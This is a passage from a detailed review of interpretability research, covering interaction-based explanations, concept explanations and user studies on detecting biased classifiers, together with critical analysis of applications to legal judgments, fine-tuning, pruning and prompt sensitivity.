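| Exact interactions, ten variables | 1,024 | 1 million | 488 |
| ProxySPEX, if it needs a tenth of the runs | about 4,300 | 4.3 million | 116 |
| SPEX | 43,008 | 43 million | 12 |
| Exact interactions, 20 variables | 1,048,576 | 1 billion | 0 |

By this count, an autoencoder trained on 500 million tokens takes about as much compute as explaining 12 prompts with SPEX. This excludes the compute for training the autoencoder itself, which can be large, and the need for a separate autoencoder at each layer an analyst wants to study.

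Measuring each active feature's effect on the output takes one extra run per feature. Finding all the interactions among 20 active features would take 2²⁰ runs, the same number as for 20 words.

Interactions can be computed from a model's outputs alone. The Berkeley group applied SPEX to GPT-4o mini, a closed model, using the probabilities of the words "True" and "False". CAVs and sparse autoencoders need the model's activations, which companies usually don't provide for closed models.

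### Which guarantees survive approximation

Exact extraction with ten selected variables preserves universal matching, but only when masking those ten variables and leaving the rest of the prompt visible. SPEX and ProxySPEX cover the whole prompt but do not guarantee universal matching. Their fidelity is measured as an average over random masks, so the error on any particular mask can be large. The effects of the interactions they find therefore may not add up to the model's output on the actual prompt.

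The loss of accuracy is considerable. SPEX achieves an R² of 0.71 on the longest film reviews, which means a typical error of 54% of the spread in the outputs, compared with about 5% for Zhang and colleagues' 100 strongest interactions.

Universal matching still holds for the simpler function that replaces the model. For example, the Harsanyi interactions of the boosted trees add up exactly to the trees' outputs, however badly the trees approximate the language model. A user could easily mistake this exact match for a guarantee about the language model.

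The effects are also no longer unique when the analyst has outputs for only 43,000 of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ masked inputs. Countless functions fit those outputs equally well, and the algorithm chooses among them by assuming sparsity or a hierarchy. Zhang's group has measured sparsity with at most about 15 variables, so it remains an assumption for long prompts. SPEX's fidelity falls on longer reviews, which could be because the assumption becomes less accurate or because the method needs more runs.

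An analyst could combine the approaches by using ProxySPEX to find ten influential words in a long prompt and then extracting their interactions exactly. For a 1,000-token prompt, this would take about 5,000 runs. The analyst would no longer have to guess which words matter, and the second step would restore exact matching for the selected words.

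## Do concept explanations help people detect flawed or biased models?

People can recognise a concept and still misjudge the model that uses it. To notice the bird classifier's shortcut, a person must see that a set of example pictures shows water, infer that the classifier relies on water, and conclude that it shouldn't. Researchers test this by giving people a model with a known fault and asking them to find the fault, judge the model or work with it. Such tests are uncommon. Rong and colleagues surveyed 97 user studies covering explanations of every kind, and list only 15 as measuring whether people detect undesired behaviour.

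People can learn a lot about a classifier by looking at pictures and the labels it assigns to them. An explanation is only worth having if it reveals more than that, so tests of explanations should use the pictures and labels alone as a baseline.

### Abstract animals with built-in biases

Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?*, made this comparison with a synthetic dataset called Two4Two. Each picture shows one of two abstract animals, Peeky or Stretchy, built from eight blocks. The animals differ in the position of one pair of legs, which is further in for Peeky and further out for Stretchy. On a scale from 0 to 1, Peekies have leg positions up to 0.52 and Stretchies from 0.48, so the legs don't reveal the class between 0.48 and 0.52.

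The researchers then added two biases. In the ambiguous range, Stretchies were more likely to be red and Peekies blue, so colour helped identify the class when the legs did not. Clear Peekies mostly had cubic blocks and clear Stretchies mostly had round ones, but shape gave no information in the ambiguous range. Background colour and posture were unrelated to the class.

A model trained on biased data may not learn the bias, so Sixt and colleagues measured what their classifier had learned by changing one attribute at a time. The R² values measure how well a straight line predicts the change in the logit from the change in the attribute.

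| Attribute changed | Predictions that flipped | R² |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leg position | 41.7% | 0.93 |
| Animal colour | 7.1% | 0.75 |
| Block shape | 3.9% | 0.31 |
| Bending (part of posture) | 3.6% | 0.00 |
| Background | 2.6% | 0.01 |

The right answer was therefore that legs, colour and shape are relevant, and background and posture are not. Shape is a borderline case, because changing it flipped hardly more predictions than changing posture did. But unlike posture, shape moved the logit in a fairly consistent direction.

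The main study had 240 participants, all with an academic degree, and 192 remained after exclusions. They watched tutorial videos, studied one type of explanation, and judged whether each of the five attributes was relevant. The baseline group saw only 50 pictures, sorted into five columns from "very certain" Peeky to "very certain" Stretchy. A second group saw counterfactuals, which were rows of generated pictures in which an animal gradually changes so that the classifier's logit rises or falls. The third group saw five discovered concepts, each represented by pictures with highlighted regions. Sixt and colleagues extracted the concepts with a variant of the factorisation used in ICE.

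| Correct answers | Sorted pictures | Counterfactuals | Concepts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leg position | 85.9% | 100% | 45.8% |
| Animal colour | 59.2% | 82.3% | 32.2% |
| Block shape | 93.0% | 90.3% | 32.2% |
| Background | 95.8% | 79.0% | 18.6% |
| Posture | 70.4% | 71.0% | 32.2% |
| All five | 80.8% | 84.5% | 32.2% |

The concept group's overall accuracy was far below the 50% expected from guessing (31.7% in the paper's text, slightly different from the table). Calling every attribute irrelevant would have scored 40%, so confusion alone can't explain the result. In this group, 81% called the background relevant and only 32% called colour relevant.

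That pattern is odd because, as one participant noted, some rows highlighted the animal but not the background, which should have led people to dismiss the background. Accidentally reversed scoring would produce the same pattern, so the raw answers are worth rechecking. Reversing the scores would give 67.8%, still below the 80.8% for sorted pictures, so the ranking would not change.

Participants' comments suggest why the concepts were hard to use. Many expected a relevant feature to be highlighted completely and consistently. But a highlighted region shows only a location, and an animal's colour, shape and posture all occupy the same pixels. Sixt and colleagues predicted this problem before collecting the data.

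The concepts also correlated only weakly with the logit (0.21 to 0.34), so even someone who understood them perfectly would have learned little about the classifier. The result is strong evidence against showing people highlighted regions from a factorisation, but weaker evidence against labelled concepts. A CAV for "red", for example, would have addressed the colour bias directly.

Sorted pictures have limits too. Only 59% of the baseline group found the colour bias, and 49% did in a preliminary study. Most people who expected every Peeky to be blue missed the bias, because the classifier followed colour as a tendency, not a strict rule. With counterfactuals, 82% found it, but the counterfactuals also changed the background slightly, which led some people to think the background mattered. The overall difference between counterfactuals and sorted pictures was not statistically significant.

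### The effect of a warning

Participants in the Two4Two study had a list of five attributes to consider, which an engineer checking a real classifier does not have. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested how much it helps to know about a possible flaw.

They trained classifiers on images in which one class had an added artefact, such as a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. To check whether a classifier had learned the artefact, they added it to images that the classifier had assigned to other classes. They called the classifier biased if this changed its prediction to the artefact's class for more than 85% of those images, and normal if no artefact did so for 10% or more.

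In the user study, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers told only one of two groups about possible spurious signals. Participants saw TCAV scores, heatmaps made with SmoothGrad, the training images that most influenced a prediction, or the predictions alone. The table gives the median ratings.

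| | Not warned, normal model | Not warned, biased model | Warned, normal model | Warned, biased model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that only TCAV enabled people to reject the biased model, and only when they had been warned. But with TCAV, the biased model's median rating was one point below the normal model's whether or not people had been warned. The warning lowered both medians by a point, which took the biased model below the middle of the scale. The warning may therefore have made TCAV users more suspicious in general rather than better at telling the two models apart, though medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to settle this.

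Willingness to recommend a model is also an indirect measure of whether people have found its flaw. In pilot studies by Sixt and colleagues, people considered a model fit for deployment even when they knew it was biased.

Still, analysts must already suspect a flaw for TCAV to help them find it, as Adebayo and colleagues showed with classifiers that estimate a child's bone age from an X-ray of the hand. One classifier relied on a hospital tag, but its TCAV scores for ordinary concepts such as the wrist did not differ significantly from a normal classifier's, so an analyst who didn't test for the tag would have missed the problem. Reliance on blurred backgrounds was hard to detect even when the analyst tested for blur.

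*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a metric for comparing explanation methods when the artefact is unknown, but a metric can't show what a person would notice.

### Positive evidence from heatmaps and demonstrations

*When more precision is worse* (Müller and Klausing, 2026) cites several works as evidence that concept explanations help people detect biases. In one of them, a study by Adebayo and colleagues, success depended on a warning. Another, *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021), tested only heatmaps.

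Colin and colleagues recruited 1,150 people and measured how well they understood a classifier by having them predict its outputs. Participants first studied images with the classifier's outputs and heatmaps, then made predictions for new images without heatmaps. One classifier was supposed to distinguish wolves from huskies but relied on the background. It misclassified half of the images, so recognizing the animals did not help participants predict its outputs. After three training sessions of five images each, people who had seen heatmaps from a method called Grad-CAM predicted 84.1% of the outputs correctly, compared with 62.9% for people who had seen no explanation.

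This shows that people can work out an isolated bias from examples. It probably helped that half of the chosen examples showed the classifier making mistakes. In a random sample of Waterbirds training images, only one in 20 would show a bird on the wrong background.

Heatmaps didn't help with a classifier that confused kit foxes and red foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest that the highlighted regions of the two species looked too similar. If the heatmap marks the ears in both, the user learns that the ears affected the classification but not which feature of them mattered. This is a good reason to try concept explanations, which are meant to identify that feature, but it isn't evidence that they succeed.

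In the two tasks where heatmaps helped, some of the least useful methods were among the best on a standard deletion score, which measures fidelity. The comparison covers only six heatmap methods, but it suggests that a more faithful explanation is not necessarily more useful to people.

Other positive evidence comes from developers demonstrating their own methods. In *CRAFT*, Fel and colleagues place an ordinary heatmap of the misclassified astronaut beside their maps of "dirt" and "ski pants", which make the error much easier to understand. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) reports finding a concept that the model should not have relied on, then searching for other images with the same artefact to find further classes it affected.

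These cases show that a skilled person can use concept explanations to find a model flaw they didn't already know about. They don't show how often other people would succeed, or whether looking through the model's errors would have revealed the same flaw.

### Noticing a background and objecting to it

Even when an explanation makes a bias visible, people may not treat it as a fault. Müller and Klausing tested this with 59 people and a simulated AI that labelled pictures of railway trespassers as dangerous or not dangerous. Participants first judged whether the label was correct. They then saw five concept images, which supposedly activated the AI in a similar way to the original picture, and rated from 0 to 100 how well the AI had done its job.

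Each participant saw 128 cases, which differed in which features the concept images shared with the original. A feature was "the same" if it matched in all five images and "varied" if it matched in only two or three. Participants had learned from an instruction video, which used a dog as an example, that too much similarity raises doubts about whether the AI can recognise other images.

| Feature | Average rating when the same | Average rating when varied |
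| --- | --- | --- |
| Distance from the tracks | 60.1 | 48.5 |
| Direction the person faces | 58.4 | 50.2 |
| Person's action | 57.4 | 51.2 |
| Background | 55.0 | 53.6 |

Participants reasonably gave the AI credit for keeping the features that matter for danger. A background that repeats in all five images suggests that the AI relies on the location, so it should have lowered the rating. Ratings were instead slightly higher for repeated backgrounds, though the difference was not statistically significant. For 40 of the 59 participants, the average ratings for repeated and varied backgrounds differed by less than five points. Of the other 19, 14 preferred the repeated background and five preferred varied backgrounds.

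When the person's distance from the tracks varied, participants gave significantly higher ratings if the background stayed the same. Such images suggest that the AI uses a shortcut, since it appears to rely on the location and ignore how close the person is to the tracks. Participants may have rated these images higher because they wanted at least something to match.

Müller and Klausing suggest that people replaced the question of whether the AI used the background with the easier question of whether the background mattered for danger. On this account, people decided that it didn't and ignored it. An earlier experiment by Müller suggests something similar. When the original picture showed someone walking on the tracks, people gave concept images of various activities on the tracks low ratings, as low as those for images that all showed the same wrong activity. People apparently treated a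 sensible generalisation as a mistake.

In the 2026 experiment, someone could notice the repeated background and still think that the AI had done its job well on this picture. Asking instead whether the AI would recognise the same danger at another station would test participants' understanding more directly. The AI was also simulated, so it didn't actually rely on the background, and participants weren't chosen for expertise in railways or AI. The experiment does show that seeing evidence of a shortcut, even after a general warning, may not make people think less of the model, but it doesn't establish that they fail to see the shortcut.

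The type of feature probably contributed. Müller and Klausing point out that earlier studies mostly used features that fit in a small image patch, such as a watermark on an X-ray. A person's distance from the tracks doesn't fit in a small patch, because the image has to include both the person and the tracks. So the background appears in every concept image whether or not the AI uses it, and the viewer has to work out what the images have in common.

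The same difficulty would arise with the bird classifier. Five pictures of gulls on lakes could represent gulls, water or the combination. In real images, the repetition would also be less obvious because the lakes would all look different.

### Working with a model that shows its concepts

A concept bottleneck model avoids some of this ambiguity. It is trained to predict concepts that people have defined, such as "plaque" or "scale" for a skin condition, and then compute its answer from those predictions. The user can read the concept values, change one and see whether the answer changes. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) tested such models with 12 dermatology specialists and trainees and with 104 people playing blackjack.

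The dermatology participants each diagnosed ten images as either melanoma or a harmless growth. The model was right on 70% of the images, but the participants agreed with its initial answer 77.5% of the time, so they must have accepted at least a quarter of its errors. Their own accuracy was 78.3%. Because everyone saw the concepts and no one made diagnoses without the model, the study can't show whether the concepts helped.

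Furby and colleagues argue that the sliders helped participants trust the model appropriately. Participants agreed with the initial answer for 65.6% of images where they used a slider and 81.8% where they didn't. But they chose when to use the sliders and may have done so mainly when the answer already looked wrong, so the sliders may not have caused the lower agreement.

The blackjack study has a better comparison, because some players saw only the model's suggested move and others also saw its concepts, such as the total of their hand and the dealer's first card. Players worked with either an accurate model, which chose the best move 98.9% of the time in testing, or an inaccurate one, which did so 81.3%. The inaccurate model was trained on cards whose aces and sevens had a different design, so it sometimes misread those cards in the game.

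| | Accurate model | Inaccurate model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement with the model, suggestion only | 79.8% | 70.4% |
| Agreement with the model, suggestion and concepts | 84.5% | 73.9% |
| Best moves chosen, suggestion only | 84.6% | 78.1% |
| Best moves chosen, suggestion and concepts | 91.0% | 81.4% |

Seeing the concepts helped people play better, and the improvement across both models was statistically significant (one-tailed p = 0.042). But seeing them didn't clearly help people recognise the worse model. Agreement rose by 4.7 points with the accurate model and 3.5 points with the inaccurate one, and each group had only about 13 people. Some of the extra agreement with the inaccurate model was presumably justified, because most of its suggestions were correct.

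The sliders provide clearer evidence that people noticed individual errors. Furby and colleagues classified 83 of the players' changes to concept values as corrections, and players made 72 of these while using the inaccurate model. This makes sense, because anyone can compare "the dealer's first card is a seven" with the card on the screen, which is easier than noticing that the model relies on something it shouldn't.

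Correcting a model's concepts didn't reliably fix its answer. When people changed the concepts in the accurate blackjack model, the suggested move tended to get worse. Some of these changes were experiments to see how the model would react. Furby and colleagues also suspect that the model and the players weighted the concepts differently.

They describe a more encouraging experiment by another team, in which people repaired a model after the combinations of concepts in its data had changed. Participants looked at images and predictions and chose which concepts to remove. The repaired model did better than one with randomly chosen concepts removed and almost as well as one with further training. A second team repeated the experiment. Deciding which named concepts don't belong is a much more specific task than looking for an unknown fault.

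### Conditions for success

The studies differ in several ways at once, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of any one condition.

| Task | What people knew about the flaw | Could an example isolate the feature? | Users | Comparison | Result with concepts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abstract animals | Five possible attributes | No, colour and shape overlap | Laypeople | 50 sorted pictures | Much worse |
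| Dog breeds | One group had a warning | Yes, for a visible artefact | About half had trained a model | Predictions only | Rejection only after a warning |
| Railway scenes | General warning about similarity | No, examples show whole scenes | Laypeople | Varied backgrounds | Hardly any reaction |
| Blackjack | Nothing specific | Yes, single cards | Mostly university staff and students | Suggested move only | Better play and many corrections |

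Telling people what to look for seems to help most when the guidance is specific. A list of named concepts or a visible card gives them something to check, whereas the general warning in the railway study changed little. The wolf and husky experiment shows that people can also detect a flaw without a specific warning, at least with heatmaps, if they see enough of the model's errors. An analyst with a biased classifier may therefore gain more from collecting images it misclassifies than from a longer list of concepts.

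Concepts also seem to help more when the feature can be isolated. They did well when each one referred to something people could inspect separately, and badly when several attributes shared the same pixels or scene. No experiment has varied how separable the features are while keeping the explanation and the task fixed, so this effect is plausible but not established.

The evidence on expertise is very limited. The study with 12 dermatology participants had no control group, and the participants were experts in skin conditions, not in how classifiers fail. Adebayo and colleagues' main results don't separate people who had trained a model from those who hadn't. The developers' demonstrations suggest that experts can find unexpected flaws, but the developers also knew their own methods unusually well.

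The positive results come from comparisons with weak baselines. TCAV did better than predictions alone, and blackjack concepts did better than a suggestion alone. The concepts did much worse when compared with 50 well-organised pictures. A useful follow-up would repeat the dog-breed study with a control group that sees the same dogs with and without the artefact, along with the classifier's predictions. If people found the flaw from those pairs, TCAV would add little.

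None of these studies tests interaction concepts. Interactions could help with scenes, because they separate the effects of parts that always appear together. In the gull example, water has its own entry in the list, so the reader doesn't have to infer its role from repeated pictures. But anyone who divides the photograph into bird and water has already thought to ask whether water matters. With a grid of unnamed blocks, users would have to notice that the blocks with large effects often contain water, and then object to it, which participants in the railway study mostly failed to do.

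The Two4Two design would suit a first test. One group of participants would see sorted pictures, another would also see interactions, and both would judge which attributes the classifier uses. Including a classifier trained without the bias would show whether interactions also lead participants to report a bias that isn't there.

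## Has mathematical rigour produced practical or safety-relevant insight?

An explanation that laypeople can't use may still help the engineers who build or audit a model. A method has given them practical insight if it revealed something they didn't know, someone confirmed the finding independently, and a simpler method would have missed it. The simpler method is often to change the input and read the model's answer. Universal matching alone meets none of these conditions, since it also holds for a network with random weights.

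Four papers from 2026 apply interactions to legal judgments, fine-tuning, pruning, and sensitivity to prompt formatting. None of them is an independent check of the method. Quanshi Zhang co-authored three. The fourth comes from Tongji University, but its corresponding author, Wen Shen, co-wrote the 2023 sparsity theorem with Zhang.

### Legal judgments

*Can LLMs Reason Soundly in Law?* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) investigates whether language models that name the right offence do so for the right reasons. In one case, Andy chases Charlie with an axe and bites him, causing a slight injury. Bob then kills Charlie with a shovel. SaulLM, a language model trained on legal texts, correctly names "assault" as Andy's offence.

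Two senior lawyers chose ten phrases in each case as the input variables. A group of 16 legal experts and volunteers then sorted them into three types. For the judgment of Andy, these were:

- relevant phrases: "chased", "with an axe", "bit" and "slightly injured"
- irrelevant phrases: "morning" and "had an argument"
- forbidden phrases, which describe what Bob did: "hit", "with a shovel", "injuring" and "death"

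An AND interaction counts as reliable if it contains at least one relevant phrase and no forbidden ones. For an OR interaction, the reliable part of the effect is the share of its phrases that are relevant. The overall score is

s = Σ |reliable effects| / Σ |all salient effects|

For Andy's case, s was 41.5% for SaulLM and 44.5% for BAI-Law, a Chinese legal model. Chen, Huang and colleagues tested four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on 100 cases from each of five legal datasets. They conclude that over half of the interactions are unreasonable or incorrect grounds for the judgment, even when the judgment is right.

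This would be an important finding, because a test of the verdicts alone would have missed it. But the score is hard to interpret without knowing what chance would produce. Four of Andy's ten phrases are relevant, so if a model gave every phrase an effect of about the same size, 40% of the single-phrase effects would count as reliable. The figure would also be 40% for ORs, and 31% for pairs joined by AND. SaulLM's 41.5% is close to these values. SaulLM may barely distinguish Andy's acts from Bob's, which would be a worse fault than the paper's conclusion suggests, or the score may be a poor measure of how SaulLM reaches a verdict.

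Masking adds to the uncertainty. The phrase "with a shovel" has an effect of 0.93 on the "assault" score, one of the largest in the case, but a single-phrase AND effect describes a text in which the other nine phrases are masked. With the axe and the bite hidden, the shovel is almost the only clue to what happened, so leaning towards "assault" is reasonable.

In the full case, the effects of "with a shovel" (0.93), "injuring" (0.19) and "death" (−1.04) add up to only 0.08. Removing Bob's attack from the case and asking about Andy again would show directly whether the attack influences the verdict, but the main experiments don't include this check.

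The experts' labels are also open to dispute. In many legal systems, people who attack someone together can be liable for each other's acts, and the case describes Andy and Bob deceiving Charlie together.

### A verdict that depends on the victim's job

Another legal case gives the clearest evidence of a fault, because SaulLM's answer changes with the victim's occupation, which shouldn't affect whether the crime was a robbery. In this case, two men rob Andy at knifepoint. SaulLM outputs "robbery" when Andy is "a judge", "a lawyer" or "a policeman", but "not mentioned" when he is "a volunteer" or "a programmer".

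An auditor could find this bias by swapping the word and reading the answers, without computing any interactions. The interactions add some detail about where the change comes from. For example, the effect of the occupation together with "a day's work" and "belongings" fell from 0.22 to 0.06 when "volunteer" replaced "judge".

However, the reliability score does not reveal the bias. It is between 81% and 84% for both versions of the case, about twice as high as in Andy's assault case. Part of the reason is the scoring rule, which counts the interaction between the occupation, "a day's work" and "belongings" as reliable because "belongings" is a relevant phrase, even though the interaction is part of the bias.

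The robbery case appears to have three relevant phrases and no forbidden ones, so 896 of the 1,023 possible AND sets would count as reliable. In the assault case, only 60 would. Scores from different cases therefore aren't comparable unless the analyst corrects for the mix of phrases.

### Fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning trains an existing language model on examples of good answers. It improves some models and harms others, and Zhang, Cheng and colleagues used interactions to find out why. They fine-tuned models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on three datasets, covering emotions in online comments, legal reasoning and general instructions. At intervals they extracted the interactions and sorted them into those the model had kept, lost or gained.

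Most of the lost interactions disappeared within about the first 1,000 training steps. They usually involved many words, had positive and negative effects that cancelled out, and almost never appeared in a second language model. In most experiments, more than half of the effect of the surviving interactions also appeared in the second model. Later training mainly added complex interactions whose effects also cancelled out. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning briefly removes noise and then overfits, and that developers could use interactions to decide when to stop.

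Three further tests are meant to show whether the lost interactions are noise: the share of the effect that doesn't cancel, the average contribution per interaction, and the error of predictions based only on those interactions. All three depend on the signed sum of the effects, so they are less independent than they seem. If the effects add up to 0, the predicted probability is 50% and the loss is 0.69, whatever the individual interactions are. If they add up to 3, the probability is 95% and the loss is 0.05. A group of interactions that cancels will therefore do badly on all three tests.

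Some of the apparent losses and gains may also come from the measurement. Under the paper's definitions, an interaction that falls below the threshold at one checkpoint and returns at the next counts as newly gained. Small changes to a model could also lead the optimiser to a different but equally good split into ANDs and ORs. Extracting the interactions several times from the same model would show how many seem to appear or disappear without training.

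Developers can already decide when to stop training by measuring the loss on held-out examples and stopping when it begins to rise. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues report that the growth of overfitted interactions is strongly correlated with the widening gap between training and test loss. This supports their interpretation, but it also means that the simpler signal was available. Interactions would be worth the extra work if they gave an earlier warning or led to a better final model, but the main experiments don't compare the two methods on either point.

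### Pruning

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?*, address a similar question about pruning, which removes parameters to make a network smaller. Accuracy may fall slightly or severely, depending on which parameters are removed. The researchers gradually pruned two image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, removing up to 50.2% of the parameters from ResNet-56 and up to 99.2% from VGG-19.

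Accuracy changed little while pruning mainly removed interactions among four or more image patches, but fell substantially once pruning began to remove interactions among three or fewer. Similarly, pruning the parts of a network that are safe to prune mainly removed the larger interactions, while pruning other parts also removed the smaller ones.

This follows partly from how interactions add up. About half of the complex interactions raise the score and half lower it, so losing many of them changes the total very little. Losing the simpler interactions that supply most of the net score must reduce it. The experiments show that interactions in trained networks do follow this pattern, which the algebra doesn't guarantee. But the experiments don't show that anything other than the lower output reduces accuracy.

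An engineer can't directly use the result to choose what to prune either. To learn which interactions pruning removes, the engineer has to prune the network and compare it with the original, and by then they can measure the pruned network's accuracy instead. Li and colleagues state that they aren't proposing a new compression method. Their explanation would become a practical tool if interactions in the original network could predict which parts are safe to remove.

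The pruning and fine-tuning papers both treat simple interactions as more trustworthy than complex ones. Chen, Huang and colleagues draw nearly the opposite lesson from simple interactions in legal judgments. They take them as evidence that models guess from a few local words, much like a model that ignores word order, and that this casts doubt on the models' ability to reason in long chains. (The score covers only the tokens of the verdict, so it doesn't test reasoning that a model writes out first.)

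Both views can be correct, because a crude rule, such as relying on water in the Waterbirds classifier, may work well on new data of the same kind and still be a bad reason for a verdict. An auditor therefore can't use the order of a model's interactions to judge whether the model reasons well.

### Prompt sensitivity

Language models sometimes change their answer when only the format of a prompt changes. Qin and colleagues compared how much the interactions in 50 open language models changed across five versions of the same prompt template. Their measure, Interaction-based Prompt Sensitivity (IPS), is the average of

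|I − I′| / ((|I| + |I′|) / 2)

over questions, pairs of templates and interactions that are salient under at least one of the two templates. Here I and I′ are the effects of the same interaction under the two templates, after rescaling.

The measure runs from 0 to 2. In the example about animals that don't lay eggs, the interaction between "lay" and "eggs" barely changed and would score 0.03. The one between "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" changed sign and would score 2. Any change of sign scores 2, even if both effects are small.

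The models' averages ranged from 1.268 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to 1.752 for Mistral-7B-v0.3. If a single interaction scored 1.268 and kept its sign, its effect would have fallen to less than a quarter of its original size. Even the most stable model therefore had very unstable interactions by this measure.

Qin and colleagues found four factors associated with lower sensitivity: fine-tuning on instructions or dialogue, a larger model, an architecture that uses all its parameters for every input, and worked examples in the prompt. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each input, were more sensitive even when the number of active parameters was similar. The first worked example usually helped the most. All four factors mainly stabilised simple interactions, which were already the most stable.

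This is the best supported of the four applications. The conclusions also held for open-ended tasks and for paraphrased or reordered instructions. Changing the threshold for a salient interaction hardly affected the models' ranking, with an average rank correlation of 0.99 across 16 thresholds. Models with a higher IPS also tended to score lower on output consistency, a simpler measure defined as the share of questions that get the same answer under different templates.

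That agreement makes IPS more credible, but it doesn't show that IPS is more useful than counting changed answers. Its supposed main advantage is that it reveals instability before the answer changes. One could test this by adding a sixth template. Among questions that got the same answer under the first five, those with unstable interactions should have their answers change more often under the sixth. Unstable interactions should also predict these changes better than the log odds of the answer, which require no masking and can also show how close a model is to changing its answer.

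The amount of computation matters in all these comparisons. The table uses ten input variables, except for the question about templates, which uses Qin and colleagues' 13-word example.

| Practical question | Runs to extract interactions | Simpler check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does the victim's job affect the verdict? | 1,024 for each version of the case | One run for each version |
| When should fine-tuning stop? | 1,024 for each example at each checkpoint | One run for each held-out example |
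| Has pruning damaged the network? | 1,024 for each image and pruned network | One run for each test image |
| Does the template matter? | 40,960 for one question and five templates | Five runs |

The extra runs could be worthwhile if the interactions led to better decisions. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues mention uses in trading models, pedestrian detection and industrial evaluation, and cite the website of SymTrustAI, a commercial diagnostic platform. They don't report results from these uses, so the examples are evidence that people are interested in the method, but not that it helps.

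### Finding a shortcut without being told what it is

Methods that look for concepts in the activations have weaker guarantees, but they make it easier to change the model and observe the result. Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues, in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026), used this advantage to look for shortcuts in finished image classifiers. Their method needs a set of held-out images with class labels, but no one has to label the backgrounds or suspect a particular shortcut. It has four steps:

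1. Collect the images that the classifier assigns to a class, cut them into patches, and use non-negative factorisation to find ten concepts in the activations, as CRAFT does.
2. For each misclassified image, move the activations one step in the direction that reduces the error.
3. Check which concepts this step switches on or off.
4. Score each concept by averaging two rates: how often the step switches it on when the classifier missed the class, and how often it switches it off when the classifier wrongly chose the class. Changes in the opposite direction count against the concept.

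A waterbird that the classifier misses still looks like a waterbird but probably has no water behind it, so correcting the answer tends to add the water concept. A landbird mistaken for a waterbird probably does have water behind it, so correcting that answer tends to remove the concept. If corrections added the concept in 80% of the first cases and removed it in 60% of the second, its score would be 0.7. Vitry and colleagues treat concepts that score above 0.55 as shortcuts.

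They then removed the suspected shortcuts from the activations of test images and ran the rest of the classifier on the result. As a control, they removed the same number of randomly chosen concepts. The second dataset, CelebA, consists of portraits, and the task is to recognise blond hair. Few of the blond people in it are men, so gender is a possible shortcut. The table gives averages over ten runs, with standard errors for the worst group.

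| | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on the worst group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds, original classifier | 82.1% | 45.9% ± 1.5 |
| Waterbirds, suspected shortcuts removed | 86.4% | 63.8% ± 4.0 |
| Waterbirds, random concepts removed | 84.8% | 43.7% ± 8.5 |
| CelebA, original classifier | 95.3% | 43.4% ± 2.5 |
| CelebA, suspected shortcuts removed | 94.9% | 53.8% ± 4.1 |
| CelebA, random concepts removed | 94.1% | 45.4% ± 17.9 |

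The Waterbirds result is good evidence that the method found something the classifier used. Removing the suspected concepts improved predictions on new images, and removing random concepts didn't help the worst group. The random-removal control is much less informative for CelebA because its results varied widely.

The Waterbirds shortcut was deliberately built into the dataset, so finding it was not a discovery. The CelebA result is more interesting. The concepts the method flagged were only weakly related to the gender labels, and the patches suggested that they represented hair length and shape. These are a plausible stand-in for gender that the dataset's usual bias label doesn't describe. The method had difficulty representing gender itself because gender depends on features spread across the face.

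The classifier was also weak before the repair. Even afterwards, its accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group was below the 74.9% that Roder and Schweighofer's ordinary network reached without any repair. The networks and training differ, but the comparison shows that a large gain doesn't necessarily produce a good classifier.

The method also depends on having enough mistakes to study. If nearly every waterbird in the held-out images were on water, the classifier would make few mistakes, and the shortcut could go unnoticed. Some mistakes also have other causes, so the method could flag a legitimate feature as a shortcut. For example, if reeds hide most of a bird, correcting the answer may switch on a "feathers" concept. Vitry and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.55 using datasets whose shortcuts they knew, and removing concepts had mixed results on a dataset of coloured digits. The evidence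 would be more convincing if the method were tested on a classifier with an unknown fault and what it flagged were then investigated independently.

### The case for exact accounting

The strongest argument for using interactions in an audit is that they provide evidence even when the model is right. Chen, Huang and colleagues point out that testing an accurate model's outputs becomes a long search for rare errors. If a model gets 99 of 100 cases right, an auditor who looks only at verdicts has one failure to learn from, while one who can examine the grounds for each verdict can learn from all 100 cases. Chen, Huang and colleagues compare this to the difference between a fair outcome and a fair procedure.

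Exact definitions also make it easier to compare models. A CAV or a sparse autoencoder feature belongs to one layer of one network, and another architecture may have no corresponding layer. Interactions depend only on each model's outputs when the same words are masked, so Qin and colleagues could use one measure for all 50 models. They had to use whole words as variables because models divide text differently. For example, Llama-2-7B splits "Elements" into two tokens, while Qwen3-8B treats it as one.

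Rigour also makes mistakes easier to find. Chen, Huang and colleagues define reliability by an explicit rule, so anyone can count the sets that would pass it and see that the standard is much more lenient in the robbery case than in the assault case. An analyst's judgement that a cluster of patches "shows water" is harder to check. These advantages help research, but they don't by themselves make a finding useful.

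### Where the guarantee stops

The theorem covers only the masked versions of one input, while safety questions usually concern inputs that nobody has tried. In the robbery case, it doesn't cover even the replacement of one phrase. The effects of all the AND interactions that contain "a judge", and of any OR interaction that consists of that phrase alone, add up to the exact change in the score when the phrase is masked. They don't give the change when "a volunteer" replaces "a judge", because that sentence isn't one of the masked versions. The auditor has to run the model on the new text, and the guarantee then applies to each text separately.

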